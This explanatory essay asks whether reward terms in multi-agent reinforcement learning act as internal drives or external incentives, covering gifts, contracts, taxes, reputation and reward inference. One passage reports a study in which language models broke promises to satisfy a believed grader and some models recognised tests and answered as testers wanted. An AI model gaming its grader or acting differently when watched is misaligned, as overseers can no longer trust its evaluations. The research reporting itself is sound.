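In Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory, acting to avoid guilt counts as extrinsic rather than intrinsic motivation. It is called introjected regulation, meaning that a person has absorbed an outside demand without fully accepting it.

This does not refute the internal reading. Ryan and Deci (2000) argue in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* that extrinsic motivation varies in how autonomous it is and can reflect either external control or "true self-regulation". Someone who cleans a river because they care about their neighbours acts for a consequence, but the motive is still their own. Inequity aversion could likewise belong to an agent without being intrinsic in the psychologist's sense. "Social preference" is the more accurate name, and researchers lose very little by using it.

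### When payment weakens a motive

The psychological label also suggests an effect that these agents do not show. *Excelsior University's Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* summarises findings by Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner that rewards can undermine intrinsic motivation by shifting control from the person to someone else. Suppose a volunteer's enjoyment of cleaning a river is worth 0.5, and a payment worth 0.3 reduces that enjoyment to 0.1. The total falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the volunteer may clean less after being offered payment.

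In a plain sum of rewards, the total would be 0.8. In fact, if the other terms stay fixed and the other agents do not change their behaviour, paying an agent to clean can never make its best policy include less cleaning. Let J be a policy's return without the payment, N the expected discounted amount of cleaning it does, and p the payment for each unit. If policy A is best without the payment and policy B is best with it, then

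J(A) ≥ J(B) and J(B) + pN(B) ≥ J(A) + pN(A)

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling J leaves pN(B) ≥ pN(A), so B includes at least as much cleaning as A.

Social preferences can break this rule because they depend on the rewards themselves. In the earlier example with β = 0.05, one more unit of reward added about 1.44 in penalties for an agent that was ahead of all the others. If the program counts payments in the running totals, a payment of 1 for cleaning leaves that agent 0.44 worse off, so it has a reason to avoid the paid work. This resembles what happens to the volunteer but has a different cause. The agent would be just as averse to a unit of reward received by luck, and the effect would disappear if the program left payments out of the totals.

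Deci and Ryan (2008) argue that there are distinct kinds of motivation, whereas most theories, they note, treat it as a single quantity that varies mainly in amount. A composite reward is such a quantity. The effect of a reward on a person also depends on how that person experiences it. According to the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Intrinsic Motivation*, whether an outside event supports or frustrates a person's psychological needs depends on their subjective experience, which temperament and personal history affect. One person may therefore take a payment as recognition, while another takes the same payment as an attempt to control them.

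A designer could try to build an agent with this trait. The agent would have to receive the payment separately from its other rewards, along with some indication of who was paying and why, and reduce its own interest in the task accordingly. The equivalence proof would not cover such an agent, because the agent would respond to a reward's source as well as its size. Calling the same number a drive in one training run and a payment in another could then produce different agents.

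## What is gained and lost by reading the term as an incentive from outside?

If an added term is an incentive from outside, someone has to supply the reward. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that reward shaping "often does not explain where the additional rewards come from", and that a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt the term. The objection has little force in a simulation, where a program can add 0.5 to a reward without taking it from anyone. It matters when reward stands for something scarce, such as money or electricity, because whoever supplies the bonus then has less. The internal reading avoids this problem because a sense of fairness changes an agent's preferences without giving it more resources.

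The external reading also changes which terms look sensible. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues used a heavy penalty for being behind, which amounts to extreme envy when read as a feeling. If an institution imposed the same penalty, it would fine people for being poorer than a neighbour until they caught up or the neighbour lost money. Guilt is easier to defend as a tax, although the rate on an apple in the earlier example was about 144 per cent and nobody received the revenue.

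### Sharing reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Willis and colleagues propose that agents pay one another out of the rewards they already earn. In what they call reward exchange, every agent makes a binding agreement to keep a share s of its reward and to divide the rest equally among the others. With two agents, agent i ends up with

s · rᵢ + (1 − s) · rⱼ

Dividing this by s gives rᵢ + [(1 − s)/s] · rⱼ, which is the prosocial reward with weight w = (1 − s)/s, so an agent that shares its reward behaves like an altruist. With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, if s is below 3/4, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. This matches the altruist's threshold of w = 1/3.

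The table compares the two when s = 0.6 and w = 2/3.

| | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist learns from | 5 | 2.67 | 4 | 1.67 |
| Altruist ends up with | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Sharer learns from and ends up with | 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1 |

The sharer's rewards are 0.6 times the altruist's, so the two have the same reasons to cooperate. But an altruist that meets a defector ends up with nothing, while a sharer receives 40 per cent of the defector's 4.

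This difference reverses the dilemma of the previous section, in which each owner did better by leaving the altruism term out. Suppose instead that each owner decides whether to commit its agent to handing over 40 per cent of its reward:

| Your payoff | The other owner commits | The other owner does not |
|---|---|---|
| You commit | 3 | 2.4 |
| You do not commit | 1.6 | 1 |

If you alone commit, the other agent has a stake in your agent's success and does better by cooperating. Your agent has no such stake, so it defects, earns 4 and keeps 2.4. Committing is therefore better for you in both columns. Willis and colleagues make the general point that giving reward away can leave the giver better off overall if it changes what the recipient does.

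Owners would still argue about how much each should hand over. If the other owner hands over 40 per cent, a promise of 21 per cent from you is enough to keep its agent cooperating, and you end up with 3.57 instead of 3. The promises must also be binding, because each owner would rather keep the money once the game is over. Some agents will still refuse to sign. In Chicken, an agent that expects the other to cooperate anyway can defect and earn 4, so it has no reason to accept an agreement that leaves it with 3.

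Agents may have to give away more of their reward in larger groups to make cooperation worthwhile. Willis and colleagues extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to n players by splitting the benefit of 3 from each act of cooperation equally among the other players. The most an agent can keep while still giving the others reason to cooperate is 3/(n + 2) of its reward, which is 3/4 for two players but only 1/4 for ten. If each player's cooperation helps just one neighbour, however, agents can keep 3/4 in a group of any size, as long as each gives the rest to the player whose cooperation it depends on.

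These thresholds come from algebra, which does not work for games like Cleanup. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) instead estimates the threshold by training selfish agents and then raising the proportion of reward they share until they start to cooperate. In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, Tilbury and Radke let each agent use a second policy to learn how much to share.

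### Fines, bonuses and contracts

Defecting in this Prisoner's Dilemma always gains 1, so any fine above 1 for defecting, or any bonus above 1 for cooperating, makes cooperating the better choice. The table uses 1.5 for both.

| | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 1.5 for defecting | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Bonus of 1.5 for cooperating | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |

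Each number in the second row is 1.5 higher than the number above it, so the fine and the bonus give an agent the same incentive, at least in a game whose length the agents cannot affect. But once both agents cooperate, the sponsor of the bonus pays out 3 every round, while under the fine nobody pays anything.

Some sponsors can only add reward. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a leader adds nonnegative side payments to its followers' reward functions. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) has the same restriction and uses payments both to find out how the players value their options and to induce them to follow prescribed strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a sponsor would have to pay each cooperator more than 1 in every round.

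Fines have drawbacks too. Agents incur them while they are learning and for as long as they explore. An agent that picks a random action in 10 per cent of rounds will defect in 5 per cent of all rounds and lose an average of 0.075 a round. Someone must also detect defection, and if the enforcer notices it only half the time, the fine has to be above 2 to deter it.

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) lets the agents agree on the fines themselves. Before play begins, they can adopt a contract that moves reward between them under stated conditions, and any agent can veto it. Suppose the contract makes a defector transfer 1.5 to the other player. A lone defector then gets 2.5 and a lone cooperator 1.5, while two defectors' transfers cancel and each still gets 1. Each agent therefore gets 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both should sign, because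 they expect to cooperate and get 3 each with the contract, and to defect and get 1 each without it.

The paper proves that if every agent can observe the full state and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, self-interested agents will maximize the group's total reward. This holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out. The theorem does not guarantee a fair split, since a contract that leaves one agent with 1.1 and the other with 4.9 is better for both than mutual defection.

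Agents can also commit to actions instead of payments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* reports that agents trained to make such commitments did better than agents with contracts for transferring reward. These commitments don't require a common currency, but someone must still enforce them.

### Gifts between agents

Giving a gift needs no agreement. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents in Harvest a beam that splits a reward of 1 equally among the agents within range. The agents also had a tagging beam, which removes its target for 25 steps. The researchers compared three ways of funding the gifts:

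- Under the zero-sum rule, each gift costs the giver 1.
- Under the fixed budget, each agent has 40 to give away in an episode and cannot keep any of it.
- Under the replenishable budget, an agent starts with nothing to give and gains 1 for every two apples it collects.

Agents lose the reward they give away only under the zero-sum rule. Lupu and Precup compare the fixed budget to government subsidies that encourage companies to switch to green technology. Both budgets add reward to the game, so an agent's return no longer measures how many apples it has eaten.

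Agents that could not give gifts and agents with either kind of budget overharvested for a long period, roughly from episode 1,500 to 3,500 of training. Zero-sum agents had only a brief dip and reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

Lupu and Precup trace much of this result to a side effect, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that rewarding restraint protects a commons. Agents act largely at random early in training, so zero-sum agents keep giving away reward by accident. They can prevent this by tagging everyone within range, and so they learn to tag accurately. Agents in all the groups eventually preserved the apples by tagging one another until few were left to pick them, but the zero-sum agents learned to aim sooner.

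Agents trained with zero-sum gifts also showed some sign of restraint. When the researchers switched off both beams, these agents harvested more sustainably than the others between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, though they too eventually became greedy. Gifting had almost stopped by the end of training. Keeping the reward is always better for an agent in the short run. The agents also all looked alike, so they couldn't give only to those that had held back.

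### Agents that learn what to pay

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) identifies a further problem with gifts. A gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has updated its policy, usually over several episodes. An ordinary learner considers only its return within one episode, so when it gives a gift, it never takes this change into account.

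Yang and colleagues give each agent a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes in the agent's observation and the others' actions and outputs how much reward to send to each of them. The agents play an episode, add the incentives they receive to their extrinsic rewards, and update their policies. They then play a second episode with the new policies. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own extrinsic return in the second episode, minus a penalty for the reward it gave away in the first.

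"Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents" proves that two agents that learn to give each other incentives reach mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player's payoff is −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for defecting alone and −3 for cooperating alone. Defecting therefore gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so a recipient becomes more likely to cooperate when its incentive for cooperating exceeds its incentive for defecting by more than 1. The recipient's cooperation is worth 2 to the giver, so the giver keeps raising the incentive for cooperating and lowering the incentive for defecting, and the difference eventually passes 1.

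The proof assumes that giving an incentive deducts nothing from the giver's own reward. In the experiments, the weight on this deduction was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup. When an agent in Cleanup received an incentive of 1, the giver lost only 0.0001, and no other agent lost the rest. A giver could still gain if the full amount were deducted, since it would lose slightly more than 1 for cooperation worth 2. But Yang and colleagues found that a larger deduction can drive the incentives to zero before the recipients have had time to respond to them.

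In Escape Room, the method came close to the best possible totals of 9 for two agents and 8 for three. Ordinary learners with an extra action for giving reward succeeded only in some runs. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other ate nearly all the apples and sent the cleaner incentives. These pairs collected many more apples than inequity-averse pairs, but the comparison may be unfair. The inequity-averse agents had a guilt weight of 0.05 and totals that faded by a factor of 0.95 a step. As calculated earlier, that combination is too weak to stop an agent from eating an extra apple.

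The incentive functions also became less accurate over time. Midway through training, the apple eater in Cleanup gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it rewarded misses too, probably because its partner hardly ever missed by then and the network no longer distinguished misses from successes.

In another test, Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The ordinary learner cooperated and the incentive giver defected, as the committed owner's agent did in the sharing example. In that example, the cooperator received 1.6 in real reward, more than the 1 it would have got from mutual defection. In this test, the cooperator's extrinsic reward was close to −3, the worst in the game. The incentive made up for this loss, but the giver gave up no reward to provide it. Unless the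 recipient's owner can spend such an incentive, the giver has manipulated the recipient rather than paid it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recipients cannot refuse an incentive and that agents might use incentives to exploit others.

The method also needs a lot of private information. A giver must know the other agents' policies and how they learn. In the decentralised version, it estimates the policies from the others' observations and actions, and it must also know their rewards. Most social preferences require less information, so the external reading solves the problem of hidden rewards only if whoever sets the incentive has access to those rewards.

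### Taxes set by a planner

In economics, an externality is an effect on other people that no price reflects, and a Pigovian tax charges for that effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, defecting always lowers the other player's payoff by 3. A tax of 3 on defecting turns the defector's gain of 1 into a loss of 2, which equals the group's loss from the defection.

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, train a central planner to set taxes in Markov games. The planner sees the full state and everyone's actions. It takes a fraction θᵢ of each agent's reward and gives each agent a fraction δᵢ of the money collected:

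Fᵢ = −θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ Σ θⱼrⱼ

Suppose one agent in Cleanup earns a reward of 10 from apples while another cleans and earns nothing. If the planner taxes the first agent at 40 per cent and gives the proceeds to the second, they end up with 6 and 4. The planner's reward is the sum of the agents' rewards, and its training penalises any gap between what it collects and what it hands out, so the two amounts should roughly match. Hua and colleagues report higher total reward than competing methods in Escape Room and Cleanup.

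The formula for the ideal tax is less convincing. It sets the tax equal to the fall in the group's total reward when one agent departs from the best joint policy. It then adds this amount to the agent's reward, although it should subtract it to discourage the departure. Because the group's total includes the agent's own gain, the tax is smaller than the harm to others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the tax is 2 instead of 3, which is still enough to deter defection. But if each act of cooperation gave the other player only 1.5, defecting would gain the agent 1 and reduce the total by 0.5, so a tax of 0.5 would leave defecting worthwhile. A planner that learns from the actual totals does not have to follow the formula, so this is a problem for the theory more than for the experiments.

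*Large Legislative Models* (2024) describes another central designer, which sets an incentive for visiting each state and learns by tracing how its incentives change the agents' next policies. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a Q-learner rewarded only for reaching its goal quickly takes a route that pollutes heavily. When the central designer adds a simple subsidy, the Q-learner switches to a cleaner detour.

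### Reputation as public information

A reputation system can change which actions are worth taking without adding anything to the agents' rewards. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) had 500 Q-learners play single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. Each agent could see its own reputation and its partner's, each either good or bad. After each round, a central system updated the reputations according to a fixed social norm. The table shows the reputation an agent gets for each action under four of these norms.

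| Norm | Defects against a bad partner | Defects against a good partner | Cooperates with a bad partner | Cooperates with a good partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Defection |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Defection |

Both of the successful norms let an agent refuse to cooperate with a bad partner and keep its good reputation, whereas Image Score and Shunning give a bad reputation to anyone who punishes a defector.

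The incentive comes entirely from how other agents will behave. Suppose everyone else has a good reputation and cooperates only with good partners. An agent that defects once gains 1. In the next round it cooperates to regain its good reputation, but its partner defects, so it gets 0 instead of 3. Defecting is a mistake if 3γ is greater than 1, so the incentive works only on agents that value the next round at more than a third of the present one, while a fine also works on less patient agents.

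Reputations also have to be visible. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), players see a partner's reputation only with probability q and otherwise assume it is good. The condition in the example would then become 3γq > 1. With γ = 0.9, partners would have to see the reputation at least 38 per cent of the time.

Even when cooperation is worthwhile, learners may not discover it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Q-learners with public reputations failed to cooperate unless the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or added a bonus to the reward. The 2026 paper's own agents, which used a different learning method, learned to treat partners according to their reputations without any change to the rewards. Chiva Gil also found that the algorithm mattered a great deal. Cooperation spread only after enough agents had started to discriminate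 between good and bad partners, and agents using some algorithms were more likely to reach that point than others.

These agents learn from extrinsic reward alone, so they have no added term to interpret as a drive or an incentive. They differ from the agents in Cleanup whose designers added a penalty for a bad reputation to the reward. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) instead uses reputation to change how agents learn. Agents with a low reputation rely mainly on their own experience, while those with a high one give more weight to what they learn from their neighbours.

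### Consent, control and enforcement

The table compares what the mechanisms need.

| Mechanism | Who pays | Who must agree | What someone must observe | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward exchange | All the agents, from their earnings | Everyone who shares | Each agent's reward | A binding agreement |
| Gifts | The giver or an outside budget | The giver | Who is within range | The environment delivers the gift |
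| Learned incentives | The giver, at a small fraction of the full price | The giver | Others' actions, and their policies or rewards | Recipients cannot refuse |
| Contracts | Whoever breaks the terms | Every agent | The behaviour that the contract covers | A binding agreement |
| Taxes | The taxed agents | Nobody but the planner | The state, actions and rewards | The planner's control over rewards |
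| Public reputation | Nobody directly | Nobody | Actions and reputations | Other agents refuse to cooperate |

All of these except reputation work only if the recipient's learning algorithm counts the payment as reward. In a simulation, the researcher ensures this. In the real world, a company that trains its own agent chooses what counts as reward, and it could leave out a competitor's gifts or a city's fines. It has a reason to include them if they change its bank balance, which is why Willis and colleagues make a common currency one of their conditions for reward exchange.

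The payment needed to motivate an agent also depends on what the agent believes. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal, who offers the contract, and an agent with a different model of how the world works. Suppose an agent will clean only if it expects to receive at least 1 for its effort, and the principal pays only for success. If the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a payment of 1.2 should be enough, but if it believes it succeeds only half the time, it will refuse anything below 2. An agent that learns by trial and error might correct this belief, but only if it tries cleaning often enough, so the principal has to work out what the agent believes before setting the payment.

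An arrangement that the agents agree to can still be bad for everyone else. Willis and colleagues give the example of colluding companies. A contract that makes it worthwhile for two sellers to keep their prices high solves a social dilemma between them at their customers' expense.

Enforcement can be a social dilemma too. When an agent in Harvest fines another for eating too much, the whole group benefits but only the agent imposing the fine bears the burden, which may be why the fining beam protected the apples only when envious agents used it. The fine was an outside incentive for the agent it hit, but imposing it was worthwhile for the other agent only because of that agent's envy.

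## Can behaviour show whether an agent has a drive or is responding to an incentive?

An agent with a guilt penalty and an agent that someone fines for defecting can play identically. If their rewards favour the same actions by the same amount, an observer cannot tell them apart by watching that one game. The observer has to change the game, the partners or the payments and see how the agents respond, which works only if the agents can still adjust their behaviour.

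### Different rewards, identical play

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of the reward remains uncertain even with unlimited data. If an agent always takes the best action, its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player facing a fine of either 1.1 or 100 for defecting will always cooperate.

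An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward, because it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In a standard model of such an agent, the odds of choosing one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in their values. Skalse and colleagues proved that this agent's policy determines its reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that move reward between an action's possible results while keeping the action's average reward the same.

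Their proofs cover a single agent, but a partner whose policy never changes is in effect part of the environment. Suppose the partner cooperates half the time. The table gives the rewards of three agents. The guilty agent has inequity aversion with β = 0.75 and α = 0, which lowers its reward by 0.75 × 4 = 3 when it alone defects.

| Agent | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting |
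|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty, β = 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fined 1.5 for defecting | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Altruist, half the other's payoff added | 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

Guilt subtracts 3 from a defector's reward if the partner cooperated and nothing otherwise, while the fine always subtracts 1.5. This partner cooperates half the time, so both penalties average 1.5. The altruist's average reward for each action is 1.75 higher than the other two agents', but adding the same number to every outcome of a one-move game is a simple case of potential-based shaping and doesn't change the difference between actions. For all three agents, cooperating is therefore worth 0.5 more than defecting. If an agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is that difference, all three cooperate 62 per cent of the time, and observing them for longer with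 this partner would not tell them apart.

This calculation assumes that the observer knows how error-prone the agents are. Otherwise, the observer can't tell a careless agent with a lot at stake from a careful agent with little at stake.

A reward inferred from an agent's play with one partner is also an unreliable predictor of its play with another. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward can fit all of an agent's behaviour in one environment and still be arbitrarily wrong wherever another environment responds differently to the agent's actions. Against a partner that always defects, the guilty agent would cooperate 27 per cent of the time and the fined agent 62 per cent.

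Observing an agent under varied conditions can remove much of the uncertainty. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved for a similar kind of noisy agent that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. Changing the discount factor helps because potential-based terms cancel only at the value of γ in their formula. Suppose a designer gives the river a potential of 5 and the orchard zero, with γ = 0.9. Arriving at the river from the orchard gives a reward of 4.5 and each further step there gives −0.5, so an agent that goes there and stays gains nothing overall. If the agent's discount factor were 0.5 and the rewards stayed the same, going to the river and staying would be worth 4, so a term that had no effect on behaviour would start to draw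 the agent there.

### Inferring altruism and an agent's own reward together

Social preferences add a complication, because an agent may do something for its own sake or for someone else's. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to infer both motives at once. In their model, agent i in a group of n learns from

Rᵢ = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ(s, aₖ)

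where the sum runs over the other agents. They call r the intrinsic reward, but it means the agent's own reward before any concern for others. The social preference is λ, the agent's altruism level. At 0 the agent is selfish, at 1 it gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own, and at −1 it loses as much as the others gain on average.

Suppose cook A keeps passing ingredients to cook B, who gets a reward for delivering dishes. A might enjoy passing ingredients, or might care about B's deliveries. An observer can find out by pairing A with cook C, who gets a reward only for cooking. If A cares about its partner, it should help with the cooking, whether or not that involves passing ingredients. If A just likes passing ingredients, its behaviour should change much less.

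Villin and Dimitrakakis turned this idea into a theorem. An observer who sees only a single group can recover the agents' own rewards only up to a form of potential-based shaping, even if the observer knows every λ. But if there is one more agent than the game needs, an observer who sees every agent in two different groups can recover each λ exactly and each agent's own reward up to a constant, provided the two groups make the environment respond to the agent's actions in sufficiently different ways. Within one group, a wrong estimate of the agent's own reward could offset a wrong λ, but the same offset would not work in the other group.

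The theorem depends on three assumptions about the agents:

- They know one another's own rewards, so they do not change their behaviour as they get to know each other.
- Each agent's altruism level is the same with every partner. Otherwise each new group would add a new unknown.
- Each agent's own reward depends only on the state and its own action.

It also assumes that they have reached a noisy version of a Nash equilibrium, in which better actions are more likely but not certain.

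The researchers' preferred method relaxes this last assumption. It first estimates which policies could have produced the recorded play, then searches for rewards and altruism levels under which those policies are nearly the best noisy responses to one another. The researchers tested it on random three-player games with 512 states, using four agents and 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each. The error in the altruism levels, scaled so that random guessing scores 1, was 0.024 when the recordings covered all four possible groups of three and 0.352 when they covered one. Two existing methods had errors of 0.855 and 3.313 with one group. A simpler method that assumes the noisy equilibrium had errors of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four, so varied groups may matter less in practice than in the theorem. That method did worse in four-player games.

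In a second test, three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One was rewarded for delivering, one for cooking and one for both, and all were selfish or slightly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0. After inferring each chef's own reward, the researchers replaced one chef with an artificial partner whose altruism they could set. With data from all three pairs, this partner behaved much like one given the chefs' true rewards, even at levels of altruism that no chef had shown. With MAMQL, an existing method that used data from one pair, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the remaining chef and sometimes left it worse off, apparently because the partner was acting on a wrong estimate of that chef's reward.

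All the agents in these tests were simulations that followed the assumed model. People may not follow it, and Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that their measure of suboptimal play may not capture human irrationality. It is also hard to check in practice whether the groups differ enough. The model also leaves out inequity aversion, because a guilty and envious agent weights others' rewards positively when it is ahead and negatively when it is behind.

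More basically, the model cannot distinguish a drive from an incentive. Suppose an institution paid a selfish agent λ times the average reward of its partners, whoever they were. The agent would behave exactly like an altruist, and the method would report an altruism level of λ. In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) make this objection to reward inference in general, writing that it "conflates agent preferences with mechanism-induced payoffs". They instead infer a hidden payment rule from how agents' actions change during learning, because different rules can lead to the same equilibrium. But their method assumes that the incentives come from the rule, while Villin and Dimitrakakis's assumes that they come from the agents, so neither method can test its own assumption.

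### Changing one thing at a time

The guilty agent, the fined agent and the altruist from the first table are indistinguishable when the partner cooperates half the time. The next table shows how much more each would get from cooperating than from defecting after a single change. A negative number means the agent would get more from defecting.

| Change | Guilty | Fined | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
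| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The partner always cooperates | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The partner always defects | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperating gives the partner 1.5 instead of 3 | −0.06 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| All the game's payoffs are ten times larger | 5 | −8.5 | 5 |
| Nobody collects fines any more | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Changing the partner singles out the guilty agent but does not separate the fined agent from the altruist. Changing how much cooperation helps the partner does separate them, because the fine does not depend on that benefit.

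Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, show that learning enough about an agent's reward can require varying its partner's behaviour. They study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. They prove that for some games, no single leader policy reveals enough about the follower's reward for the leader to choose well later, even with infinitely many observations. Their algorithm varies the leader's policy to provoke informative responses. With this algorithm, the leader's remaining loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of interactions, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions.

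Researchers can also rescale the payoffs without changing the dilemma, as Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) did during training in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. Agents that exchanged fixed-size tokens became less cooperative under most of the changes, and sometimes did worse than agents with no added incentives. In the paper's own method, agents exchange payments based on the differences between their rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector and its victim in effect swap payoffs, so the defector gets 0 and the victim 4. These agents kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when one schedule brought all rewards close to zero.

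Insensitivity to scale therefore doesn't show that an agent has a drive, because an outside payment can also grow with the stakes. If an institution charged agents exactly what the guilt formula requires, they would match the guilty agent in every row of the table until the institution closed. An observer can identify the formula by changing the game and the partners, but to find out where the term comes from, the observer has to change the payment rule or move the agent out of its reach.

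If the internal reading is right, the reward term is part of the agent and moves with it to a new game. A guilty agent should then still avoid exploiting cooperators in a game without fines, while a selfish agent that replaces it in the original game should exploit them. If the external reading is right, the term is part of the original game, so the agent that leaves should start to defect and its replacement should learn to cooperate.

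An agent with a drive can still respond to incentives. In the first row of the table, a bonus of more than 0.5 for defecting would make defection the better choice even for the guilty agent and the altruist. The bonus needed measures how strong the drive is in that situation, and a selfish agent would need none.

### Beliefs, mistakes and internal evidence

An experimenter can change what some agents believe about their rewards without changing the rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, does this with large language models. It tests whether a model is doing what its developers intended or what it believes its grader, the program that scores its answers, would reward. The two aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

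The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. The first copy's documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task, and the second's that it rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. With a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, before any safety training, the first copy broke the promise 87 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent. With an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The task was the same for both copies, so the gap measures how far behaviour depended on beliefs about reward.

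Researchers could run a similar experiment by telling one copy of an agent that fines are still in force and another that nobody collects them. This would not work on the small networks that play Cleanup, because they have no beliefs that a document could change. Capable models pose a different problem, because some recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose what they thought the testers wanted.

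Behaviour that seems to reveal a motive can also come from a mistake. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, point out that a player may cooperate because it cares about its partner, because it expects a favour in return, or because it has misjudged its partner. A player that defects may be short-sighted rather than selfish. Their model therefore estimates preferences about the player's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, together with habits such as looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action or choosing at random.

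Models of this kind that the researchers fitted in one social dilemma helped to predict choices in two others. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and simple choice tasks did not predict those choices consistently. Prediction across dilemmas is the sort of evidence needed to support the internal reading, but the researchers had instructed the language models to play characters with particular priorities, so some of the consistency may come from the instructions.

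Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this activity under two prompts that are identical except that one describes the model as generous and the other as selfish, then tests whether the features that differ affect how much the model gives away. This test can identify which internal processes produce generous choices, but it cannot show that the generosity is a drive, because an agent that gives only to avoid a fine must also have some internal process that makes it give.

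### When the term is withdrawn

The predictions about abolishing a fine apply to agents that can still learn. Developers often freeze an agent's weights, the numbers that define its policy, when training ends, so later rewards, whether intrinsic or external, can't change that policy. A frozen agent that learned to cooperate under a fine will keep cooperating after the fine is removed, much as an agent with a drive would. Two agents that learned from identical reward values have identical policies, so tests on frozen copies can't show whether the designer thought of those values as guilt or as a tax.

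Agents that keep learning can change their behaviour after the reward term is removed. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) added a planner that learned to reward and punish two players in three games. After 4,000 episodes, they switched the planner off and let the players learn for another 4,000. The table gives each game's payoffs, in the order used for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs.

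| Game | Payoffs | Without the planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3, 2, 3.5, 1 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 0, 2, 1 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an observer could easily have mistaken the players for altruists just before the switch, because the planner was by then giving out and taking away almost no reward. It had moved from rewarding cooperation to punishing defections, which were rare.

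The Stag Hunt shows the opposite risk. The players kept cooperating without the planner, but they had acquired no concern for each other. In that game, a selfish player does better by cooperating whenever the other is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate, and the planner had raised that likelihood well above 50 per cent. Continued cooperation is evidence of a drive only if a selfish agent in the same position would not benefit from cooperating.

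The collapse of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not prove that the agents were responding to an external incentive either. Two agents that were still learning would also drift back to defection if a designer deleted a guilt penalty from their reward. The result depends on what the experimenter removes, because closing an institution leaves a guilt term in the agent's own code untouched, whereas deleting that term changes the agent.

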